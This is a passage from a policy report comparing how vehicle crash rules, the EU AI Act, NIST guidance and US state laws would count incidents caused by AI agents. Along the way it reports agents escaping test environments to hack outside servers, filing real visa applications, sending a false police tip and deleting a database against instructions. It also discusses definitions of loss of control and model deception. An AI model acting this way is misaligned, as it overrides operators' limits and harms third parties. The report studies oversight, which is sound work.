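The Level 2 total is less certain. Craft Law Firm's *Autonomous Vehicle Accidents* counts 5,202 incidents across both classes. Subtracting between 1,493 and 2,450 automated-driving crashes leaves about 2,800 to 3,700 for Level 2, but this estimate is rough because the firm may have counted some crashes more than once. To estimate the paperwork burden, NHTSA forecasts about 3,704 Level 2 reports and 5,425 automated-driving crashes a year. The second forecast is almost six times the number of such crashes that companies reported in the year to June 2026.

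Press reports sometimes merge the two classes. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Half of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) Crashes Are Waymos* (2026) describes a study of 2,150 incidents from both classes. Waymo had just over half of them, but the headline is wrong because Waymo's robotaxis are not driver assistance systems. The share is also misleading because about 82% of the incidents involved only property damage, which companies must report much more often for robotaxis than for Level 2 cars.

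### Why NHTSA warns against comparing makers

Even within one class, a higher count may mean only that a company knows more about its crashes. Robotaxi operators usually learn of a crash quickly and in detail. The maker of a privately owned Level 2 car may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts it, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data can therefore report more crashes than a rival whose cars do not, even if both systems are equally safe. This may explain part of Tesla's large share. NHTSA warns readers not to treat the reports as "statistically representative of all crashes".

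Companies have also put some systems in the wrong class, and NHTSA is working with them to correct the records. In its charts, NHTSA used to classify automated-driving crashes by the equipment on the car, but it now classifies them by the system that was engaged. Outsiders cannot always check a system's classification, because companies may ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the crash narrative, and whether the car was operating within its intended conditions.

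The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes the reports as useful for monitoring incidents but insufficient for comparing systems, because a crash count depends on how much a system drives and how difficult that driving is, as well as on how the system behaves.

Jang compared how often automated cars hit the vehicle ahead with how often another vehicle hits them from behind, a comparison that doesn't require mileage data. Among crashes above a severity threshold, the ratio was 0.121, or about one to eight, compared with 1 for human drivers. This suggests that automated cars rarely fail to stop in time, but the ratio would also fall if they braked in ways that surprised the drivers behind them. In 2023, NHTSA investigated whether cars run by the robotaxi company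 Cruise had this fault.

Jang also found that differences in occupancy explained about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between automated and human-driven crashes. An empty robotaxi has nobody inside to injure. The towing criterion is also unreliable, because it partly reflects how fleets recover their cars. A company may have to tow a lightly damaged robotaxi that a private owner would have driven home.

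### California's disengagement reports and Tesla

From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies with testing permits to report their test miles and every disengagement, meaning any time a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or other concern. The last annual reports covered more than 9 million miles, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026).

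The reports excluded every system below Level 3. Tesla used that boundary when it told the DMV, in a letter published by Electrek, that the final release of its city-driving feature would still be Level 2. Tesla has logged only 562 autonomous test miles in California since 2016, and none since 2019, according to Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026). In July 2025 it started a service it called "robotaxi" in the San Francisco Bay Area, but human drivers operate the cars with Full Self-Driving, so the service added no test miles.

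These reports list no disengagements for Tesla, but its drivers may still have had to take over. In January 2022 the DMV was reconsidering whether Full Self-Driving belonged under its autonomous vehicle rules. If the DMV had decided that it did, Tesla would have had to disclose its disengagements and all its crashes on public roads, even those under manual control, according to Claims Journal's *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (2022). Reclassification could therefore have added a great many entries to Tesla's empty record without any change to the software. The Level 2 label also has a drawback for Tesla, since California now requires 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before a company can test an ordinary car without one.

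The reports also left out driving under deployment permits, which cover commercial robotaxi services. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly, but its last disengagement report covered about 3.3 million test miles.

California ended disengagement reports in April 2026. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV says the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. A company that told its drivers to take over early could look worse than one that let them wait. Companies must now report system failures, stranded vehicles, sudden braking during tests and miles travelled, including commercial miles. The DMV can also use demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media coverage to decide whether a vehicle is autonomous, so the manufacturer's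 own label matters less.

### What miles change

According to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, the developer Nuro recorded 244 disengagements over 157,561 test miles in 2025, or one every 646 miles. If Waymo had recorded the same number over its test mileage, its rate would have been one every 13,700 miles. Comparing only the counts would hide this difference. Even the rates would not rank the companies fairly, since their drivers may take over for different reasons.

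Federal crash reports don't include total miles driven, so analysts have to get the mileage from other sources. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimates from Waymo's published milestones that its cars drove about 116 million miles without a human driver in four cities during the period studied. The true figure could plausibly be between 100 million and 130 million, so the same crashes give a rate of 6.3 per million miles at the low end of that mileage range and 4.8 at the high end.

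Those rates imply about 630 Waymo crashes. Tesla's Austin robotaxis had 14 between the launch in mid-2025 and January 2026, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas, in* 2025. Waymo's count is 45 times higher, but Tesla's cars would have needed to drive at least 2.2 million miles to match Waymo's rate:

14 ÷ 6.3 ≈ 2.2 million miles

Reuters described the Austin service as a small pilot in February 2026, so Tesla's crash rate was probably higher than Waymo's. The federal order does not require Tesla to publish the mileage needed to check this.

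Mileage is also hard to interpret without a clear definition of an incident. In mid-2026 a Tesla executive told investors that the company's unsupervised robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Fox Business, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). He added that any reported incidents involved others hitting stationary Teslas. Waymo's rate includes crashes of that kind, and at that rate 380,000 miles would produce only about two reports. The absence of "notable" incidents over that distance is therefore weak evidence that Tesla's cars are safer.

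Comparisons with human drivers also depend on which crashes are counted. Waymo claims 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than the average human driver over 127 million miles. Fortune (2026) reports this claim alongside the view of David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human-driven one. Both could be right, because Waymo's figure covers only serious-injury crashes, while Zipper is talking about crashes of any kind on comparable trips.

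### How far the parallel with software agents holds

Kumar and colleagues' registry includes self-driving cars as agents, but the cars' failures are much easier to count than those of other agents. Driving is a bounded task, and a collision is nearly always a failure of some kind. An agent that deletes a database may have made a serious mistake or done exactly what the user asked, so whoever records the deletion has to know the user's instructions.

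A crashed car also has an identification number and a company responsible for it, but Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had broken into its systems. The 30-second rule has no obvious equivalent for coding agents, because their faulty code may run for weeks before it does damage.

Miles driven are a natural measure of exposure for automated cars, and software agents have no measure that is as widely accepted. But miles are imperfect, because a mile in a crowded city does not represent the same exposure as a mile on an empty motorway.

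Level 2 cars resemble software agents more closely than robotaxis do, because private owners use Level 2 cars and the maker may not learn what happened in a crash. A developer whose agent runs on customers' own computers has the same difficulty, and a legal duty to report covers only the incidents the developer hears about.

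## How the EU AI Act handles agents and autonomy

The US crash order sets different reporting criteria for different levels of automation. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, mentions levels of autonomy in its definition of an AI system but does not classify systems by autonomy or define agents. Under the Act, whether a company must report an incident depends mainly on what its system is for and how powerful the underlying model is.

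### What "varying levels of autonomy" means

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system must have explicit or implicit objectives and infer from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, text or decisions, that can affect a physical or virtual environment. It may adapt after deployment, but it does not have to.

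Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and an ability to work without human intervention. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, first published in February 2025, set a very low threshold for autonomy. A system fails the threshold only if people operate it entirely by hand. It passes if it can generate an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly, even if a person had to type in the input.

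Under the EU AI Act, an AI system must be designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy". A chatbot that answers one question and a coding agent that works overnight both meet this condition, and the phrase doesn't distinguish between them. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should consider a system's autonomy when they design human oversight, but the guidelines include no scale for measuring it.

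The requirement to infer excludes more systems, because Recital 12 leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. A simple thermostat is an agent under Russell and Norvig's definition, and IBM calls some rule-following programs agents, but none of these are AI systems under the Act. The Act does cover some systems that few people would call agents, such as a spam filter trained on labelled emails, which is one of the Commission's examples of an AI system. A count of AI systems under the Act would be a poor substitute for a count of agents, because it would include many systems that only classify or predict.

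The Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the guidelines do not clarify the definition, which was their purpose.

### Agents in the 2026 amendment and guidance

No 2026 EU amendment or guideline appears to have added a legal definition of an agent. In March, *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compared eleven laws and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI. The clearest EU description it found comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The description has no legal force and, much like the OECD's, limits "agentic AI" to systems that coordinate several agents.

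The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists its main changes as later dates for high-risk systems, a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and simpler paperwork for smaller companies. None of these changes is about agents. Raji and Bashir found that the EU had no governance framework specific to agents.

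One change nevertheless affects whether some agents count as high-risk. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a machine. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system is now a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems meant only for user assistance, automation or convenience do not qualify. An agent that helps a technician look up settings on a factory machine is therefore not a safety component, even though it operates inside a regulated product.

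The Commission also issued draft guidelines in 2026 on high-risk classification and on transparency, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Guidelines can explain how the existing legal categories apply to agents, but they cannot create new ones. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November, members of the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil society groups, were still discussing whether to work on agents.

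Osmond and Jego argue that "levels of autonomy" is the wrong idea. In their view, a system becomes an agent when developers put a model in a loop in which it acts, observes the result and acts again. That would give a clearer test of which systems to count than the Act does. But it cannot replace a measure of autonomy, because two agents with the same loop may differ greatly in how often they stop for approval, which Feng and colleagues' levels describe.

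### How an agent comes under duties

An agent can come under the Act's duties through its purpose, its model or its contact with the public.

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include safety components and systems for sensitive areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use its provider intends. An agent sold to screen job applicants is high-risk whether it works alone or asks a recruiter to approve every step.

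The Act places extra obligations on the developer of an agent's model if it is a general-purpose model with systemic risk. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that these duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. They don't apply to another company that builds an agent with the model.

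Article 50 sets transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. For example, a company that offers an agent that talks to customers must generally make sure those customers know they are dealing with AI. Article 50 does not require anyone to report incidents.

All-purpose agents fit badly into the high-risk category because they have no narrow purpose. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a corporate assistant whose purpose is clearly limited because it helps one department with certain tasks. An all-purpose office agent, by contrast, might book flights, reconcile invoices and rank job applicants, and only the ranking falls in a high-risk area. If the provider's terms prohibit customers from using the agent for hiring, it will probably stay outside the category.

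Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. But a typed request may be enough to change the purpose of an all-purpose agent, so a small firm could conceivably take on obligations written for software manufacturers without noticing.

Osmond and Jego raise two further objections. First, they argue that an agent's intermediate steps are unforeseeable, which undermines rules based on intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. This goes too far, since a provider that lets an agent delete files can foresee that it may delete the wrong ones, even if nobody can predict when. Their second objection is stronger, and concerns the Act's distinction between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. A company that takes a freely available model, adds an agent loop and connects it to a live database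 has made most of the decisions that determine what the agent can do, but someone else trained the model.

### The two duties to report serious incidents

As of July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. US states have since passed such laws. The EU imposes two separate reporting duties.

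| | Article 73 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Who receives the report | The national market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline in the Act | As soon as a causal link is established or reasonably likely, and within 15 days of learning of the incident; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | "Without undue delay" |

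The Code of Practice, which model developers can sign voluntarily to show compliance, adds fixed deadlines to Article 55. In the version published in July 2025, a first report is due within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. Article 73 also allows a provider to send an incomplete report first and finish it later, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains.

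Both duties use the definition of "serious incident" in Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
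- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act's definition of a serious incident is narrower than the OECD's definition of an incident, which does not require harm to property to be serious or disruption to be irreversible. The Act's definition also leaves out hazards, so EchoLeak, a Copilot flaw that nobody is known to have exploited, would not qualify. The Replit deletion probably would not either, because Jason Lemkin recovered his data.

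The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns. A threshold this high works against that aim, because near misses and minor failures are often the first signs of a pattern.

### Which dates now apply

The 2026 amendment moved the dates for high-risk systems but left the other relevant dates alone.

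| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55 | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Office's enforcement powers over those models | August 2026 |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Incident reporting for high-risk systems (Article 73) | 2 August 2026, but with little practical effect yet |
| Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
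| Requirements for high-risk systems embedded in products | 2 August 2028 |

Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, seems to have applied since 2 August 2026. The amended text of *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application* postpones three sections of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. But the postponed sections contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so the reporting duty covers few systems, if any, until December 2027. If national authorities publish a total of zero reports for 2026, that will not show that high-risk systems were safe.

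### What the AI Office has counted so far

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether Article 55 required it to. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) note that the breach killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and arguably did no serious harm to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance is not binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the breach was reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

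OpenAI did not formally report another case, in which its models left a test environment in May 2026 and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a report, and said that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Soares says the Act required a report, while Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. A count of formal reports would include the Hugging Face incident but omit the RubyGems one, although the regulator knew about both.

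Another limit is that the Code of Practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines, but none for an event like the posts OpenAI's agents made on a German wiki, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

The Commission has since requested more information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies over agents that hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' own disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article.

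Uuk reports that by November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU. Anthropic, for example, could truthfully answer with either four incidents or seven test runs, so the Commission will not be able to compare the two companies' answers unless it specifies what counts as one incident.

### An office agent deletes a small firm's records

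Suppose a ten-person architecture practice in Belgium subscribes to an office agent that can read email, edit files and update the client database. A software company in Ireland built the agent on a large US developer's model. The model counts as having systemic risk under the Act. An employee asks the agent to merge duplicate client entries. The agent deletes the database instead, and the practice has no backup.

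*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions a similar real case, in which an agent with access to a user's machine made unintended changes and left the computer unusable. In the invented case, quite possibly nobody would have to report an AI incident.

1. The agent is an AI system. It works out its own steps from a short request, which easily meets the Commission's test of autonomy.
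2. It is not high-risk. Its provider intends it for general office work, which is not one of the sensitive areas, and it is not a safety component.
3. Nobody has to report under Article 73, which covers only high-risk systems. The architects' duty as a deployer to warn the provider about risks is also limited to high-risk systems.
4. The Irish company has no duty under Article 55, because it did not develop the model.
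5. The US developer has a duty under Article 55 only if the deletion is a serious incident. Even then it can report only what it learns about.
6. If the database contained personal data, the architects will probably have to notify their data protection authority within 72 hours under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The loss of personal data can be a breach even if no outsider saw it.

The fifth step is the hardest to settle. Taylor Wessing reports that, under the draft guidance for Article 73, the seriousness of harm to property depends partly on how important the property is and how permanent the damage is. If the same approach applies under Article 55, the loss of every client record might be serious for a ten-person practice if it were permanent, but almost certainly not if the architects had restored the data from a backup within an hour.

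Another, less obvious argument for reporting rests on the definition's wording on fundamental rights, which does not include the word "serious". EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right, so if the deletion broke the GDPR's security rules, a strict reader could call it a serious incident however small the firm. That reading would cover a very large number of ordinary data losses, which the legislators probably did not intend. DLA Piper notes that businesses have criticised the definition because the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined.

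Lack of information is also a practical obstacle. The US developer may see the requests that reached its model, but not whether a database in Belgium was deleted or later restored. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs and details of the tools an agent used, so that investigators can trace what went wrong. In this case, those records would be spread across three companies, and the company with the reporting duty would be the furthest from the damage.

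| Count | Would the deletion appear? |
|---|---|
| Article 73 reports | No |
| Article 55 reports | Only if the model's developer learns of it and considers it serious |
| Data breach notifications | Probably, but as a loss of data |
| OECD's monitor | Only if news outlets cover it |
| AI Incident Database | Only if someone submits it with enough evidence |
| Wang and colleagues' criteria | Yes, if it reaches one of their databases |
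| Telukunta and colleagues' criteria | Yes, if it reaches one of their sources with a detailed account of the failure |

The result would be different if the Irish company had marketed the same software, with the same autonomy, for screening job applicants. The system would then be high-risk. If it permanently deleted a firm's application files in January 2028, the Irish company would have to report the loss under Article 73 if the harm was serious. If the company learned of the deletion on 5 January, it would have until 20 January to report it.

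### Whether the Act needs to name agents

A Commission spokesperson said in September 2026 that the EU already has "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, broadly agrees. He told Soares that the AI Office can test models, require changes and restrict or recall dangerous ones, but needs more political backing, money and expertise.

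Critics see gaps in the law itself. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market. It is unclear how the AI Office's powers apply to an unreleased model that damages a real system during a test. The Commission's answer is that the developer's duties to manage risk cover a model's whole life. That does not settle whether the Office's power to withdraw models from the market applies to one that has not been released.

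The Commission is right that the Act covers agents without naming them. The Act's definition of an AI system easily includes agents built on language models, and OpenAI's report on Hugging Face shows that the reporting duty can work for an incident involving agents. But a system can be covered by the Act without being covered by its reporting rules. The office agent is an AI system at every step of the example, yet it may not appear in any EU count of AI incidents. The reports that do arrive also depend on the companies' own judgement. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, warns that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

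A legal definition of "agent" would not close this gap on its own. The architects' loss goes unreported because the agent has no high-risk purpose and its provider did not develop the model, and both would still be true if the Act defined it as an agent. A definition with duties attached might also encourage companies to design or describe products so that they fall just outside it, much as Tesla's Level 2 label kept its drivers' takeovers out of California's reports. Changing the Commission's reporting template for models with systemic risk would help the statistics more. The template is already published, as the law firm network act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes. If it included fields for whether the system had acted through tools and what a person had approved, the AI Office could count agent incidents among its reports without any change to the law.

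## NIST's agent definitions and US state laws on AI incidents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that develops technical standards, has described AI agents in several voluntary documents since 2025. California, New York and Illinois have passed binding laws that require incident reports, but these apply to companies that train very large models, whether or not those models act as agents. Many agent failures that meet NIST's definition of an incident therefore don't have to be reported under any state law.

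### How NIST's description of an agent changed

NIST's January 2023 AI Risk Management Framework does not define agents separately. As Osmond and Jego point out, it covers them under its general definition of an AI system: an engineered or machine-based system that can, for given objectives, generate outputs that influence real or virtual environments. The definition does not require a generative model, tools or planning. It also does not require the system to infer anything, so a thermostat that automatically switches on the heating arguably qualifies, although it is not an AI system under the EU's AI Act.

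Osmond and Jego object that the framework relies on testing and validation, which they say cannot assess a system that works out its own steps. But Anthropic's escape tests did assess such systems, by running an agent many times and measuring how often it took a forbidden step.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The OECD notes that it places the security of agents under generative AI. A NIST passage in Finadium's *NIST finalizes guidelines for adversarial attacks on AI systems* describes an agent system that selects from a configured set of external programs and runs them with details supplied by a language model. The passage is an illustration for security engineers and gives no formal criteria, but the agent it describes relies on a language model and tools. A self-driving car without a language model does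 not fit this description, and neither does a chatbot without tools.

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026) states those assumptions explicitly. It defines an agent system as at least one generative model and scaffolding that gives the model tools "to take a range of discretionary actions". The word "discretionary" seems to exclude programs whose developers fixed every step in advance. NIST also treats "AI agents" and "agentic AI" as synonyms, whereas the OECD generally reserves "agentic AI" for several agents working together.

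The request then narrows its scope to systems that can affect "external state", meaning persistent changes outside the agent itself. It excludes chatbots and document-retrieval systems that aren't set up to act autonomously. A coding agent that edits files is in scope, but a research agent that reads a hundred web pages and displays a summary probably isn't, though it would count as an agent under OpenAI's or Anthropic's definition.

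NIST's request excludes the misuse of agents for cyberattacks, so it does not cover the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, even though Claude Code clearly meets the definition of an agent. EchoLeak is a closer call. NIST asks about hidden instructions that hijack a model, but Copilot was mainly retrieving documents to answer questions, and a data leak does not obviously change anything outside the system. This scope is sensible for a request that seeks useful comments on security, but a researcher who used it to select cases for an incident database would leave out both incidents.

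NIST also asked whether agents are widely deployed on the open internet and how the volume of their traffic could be tracked. Answers would supply part of the exposure figure that incident databases lack. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. This finding reflects the opinions of those who chose to reply and doesn't measure how often agents cause harm.

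NIST's wording became looser again in February 2026, when *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* described agents only as "capable of autonomous actions". The initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and identity. Its guidelines will be voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

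NIST has since published work on how agents identify themselves and get permission to act, including Booth's post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Identity matters for counting incidents because an investigator has to know whose agent did the damage. Hugging Face did not know this when it first disclosed its breach.

### An incident without a victim

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the most detailed federal definitions in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" (SI) is the US government's preferred term for advanced AI. The document defines agents as systems that can interact with an environment, receive information and autonomously carry out actions towards a specified goal. It adds that they "typically"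 consist of a generative model with scaffolding and tools, so a system without a generative model could qualify.

| NIST document | Generative model? | Scaffolding and tools? | Effects outside the system? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Not required | Not required | Outputs must influence a real or virtual environment | Very little |
| Adversarial machine learning taxonomy (2025) | Assumed | Tools assumed | The agent runs external programs | Systems without a language model; chatbots without tools |
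| Request for information (January 2026) | Required | Required | Persistent changes required | Most chatbots and retrieval systems; agents that only read |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative (February 2026) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Systems that cannot act autonomously |
| Key practices (October 2026) | Typical | Typical | The agent must act in an environment | Systems that only produce answers |

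The October guidance also defines a control incident as an event in which an agent does something significant and "uninstructed" that breaches the limits its operator placed on the task or weakens the safeguards that keep people in charge of the agent. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. A control incident does not require harm to any outsider, so the category includes many events that the OECD would class as hazards or would not record at all.

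*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's tests. A model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. In May and August 2026 it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Hardly anyone was worse off, but the model had left the environment its operator told it to work in. This would be one control incident if counted by episode, or 20 if counted by application.

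"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. An agent that obeys malicious text hidden in an email is following an attacker's instructions, so a real EchoLeak attack would be a cybersecurity incident, not a control incident. GTG-1002 was not a control incident either, because the operators wanted the attacks. The Replit deletion fits the definition well, because Jason Lemkin had forbidden any changes.

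The Kiro outage is harder to classify. Under the guidance, a control incident could involve an agent exploiting a misconfiguration that a person introduced by mistake, so Amazon's explanation that an engineer had overly broad permissions would not exclude the outage. But someone would still have to show that deleting the environment broke an explicit or implicit Amazon policy.

NIST uses more than one definition of an incident. In May 2026 it held a workshop on incident management with more than 400 participants. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026) describes the resulting report as covering attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, as well as malfunctions and unintended actions. GTG-1002 and a real EchoLeak attack would both fall within that wider scope. NIST published the report less than three weeks after the guidance that excludes them from control incidents.

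None of these NIST documents contains a count of agent incidents. That could change, because the October guidance calls on companies to notify the government, and Hoefer describes channels for sharing incidents and near-misses with the three agencies. But a total built from voluntary reports would depend on which companies took part. The guidance also calls for each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and defers further work on severity scoring, so two companies could grade the same event differently.

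A stricter federal system may follow. In October a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. According to Hoefer, the task force is also interested in hacks and jailbreaks, so it would probably count more incidents than a tally of control incidents alone.

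### What the state laws cover

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It was the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law defines a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and it is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

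All frontier developers in California must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must publish a safety framework and face civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
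- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- "Loss of control of a frontier model" causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes with "no meaningful human oversight". Autonomy therefore affects which incidents count, but mainly for events this large. The statute does not define "loss of control".

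Legislators narrowed these rules before the bill passed. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". An earlier Assembly analysis describes a $100 million revenue threshold for large developers, which a committee added to avoid overburdening smaller startups. The final law raised the threshold to $500 million.

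New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The text that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined an incident much more broadly. It included the theft or escape of a model's weights, and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Such an event counted only if it provided demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt. Legislators later amended the act, and its definition of an incident now closely follows California's.

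Illinois's SB 315, a similar law for large frontier developers, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and New York gives them 72 hours. If a developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that loss of control of its model has injured someone, it must report to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March. California also requires developers to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

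These deadlines do not limit how long an incident can go unnoticed. Hoefer describes another Anthropic test, in which a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Even if the tip had been a reportable incident, a 72-hour limit would not have started until late September.

### A theft, an escape and a lost database

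Three invented events, all in 2027, show how little the laws capture.

In the first, intruders copy the weights of a frontier model from a large developer's servers. The theft could be extremely serious because the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw the copy. But California and New York require a report only if death or bodily injury results. The theft would become reportable if someone used the copy a year later in an attack that injured people and the developer could trace the attack to its stolen model. NIST would not call the theft a control incident, because people carried it out. The EU's voluntary code of practice does cover serious cybersecurity breaches.

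In the second event, which resembles the Hugging Face breach, an agent leaves its test environment, breaks into another company's server and copies the answers to its test. This is a control incident under the October guidance. Under state law, it is not a loss-of-control incident because no one is injured, and the damage is far below $1 billion.

The remaining category is deception, where the exception for tests might not apply because a test of hacking skill is not designed to make a model deceive its developer. But the agent must have deceived the developer itself, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that falsified its logs to hide the break-in might qualify, but one that only found and used an open network connection probably would not. The developer makes this judgement first, and if it decides that the event does not qualify, the state may never learn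 of it.

In the third event, a ten-person accounting firm in Chicago asks an office agent to tidy its files but tells it not to delete anything. The agent deletes the client records, and the firm has no backup. A small software company built the agent on a large developer's frontier model.

| Event | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | NIST control incident (voluntary) |
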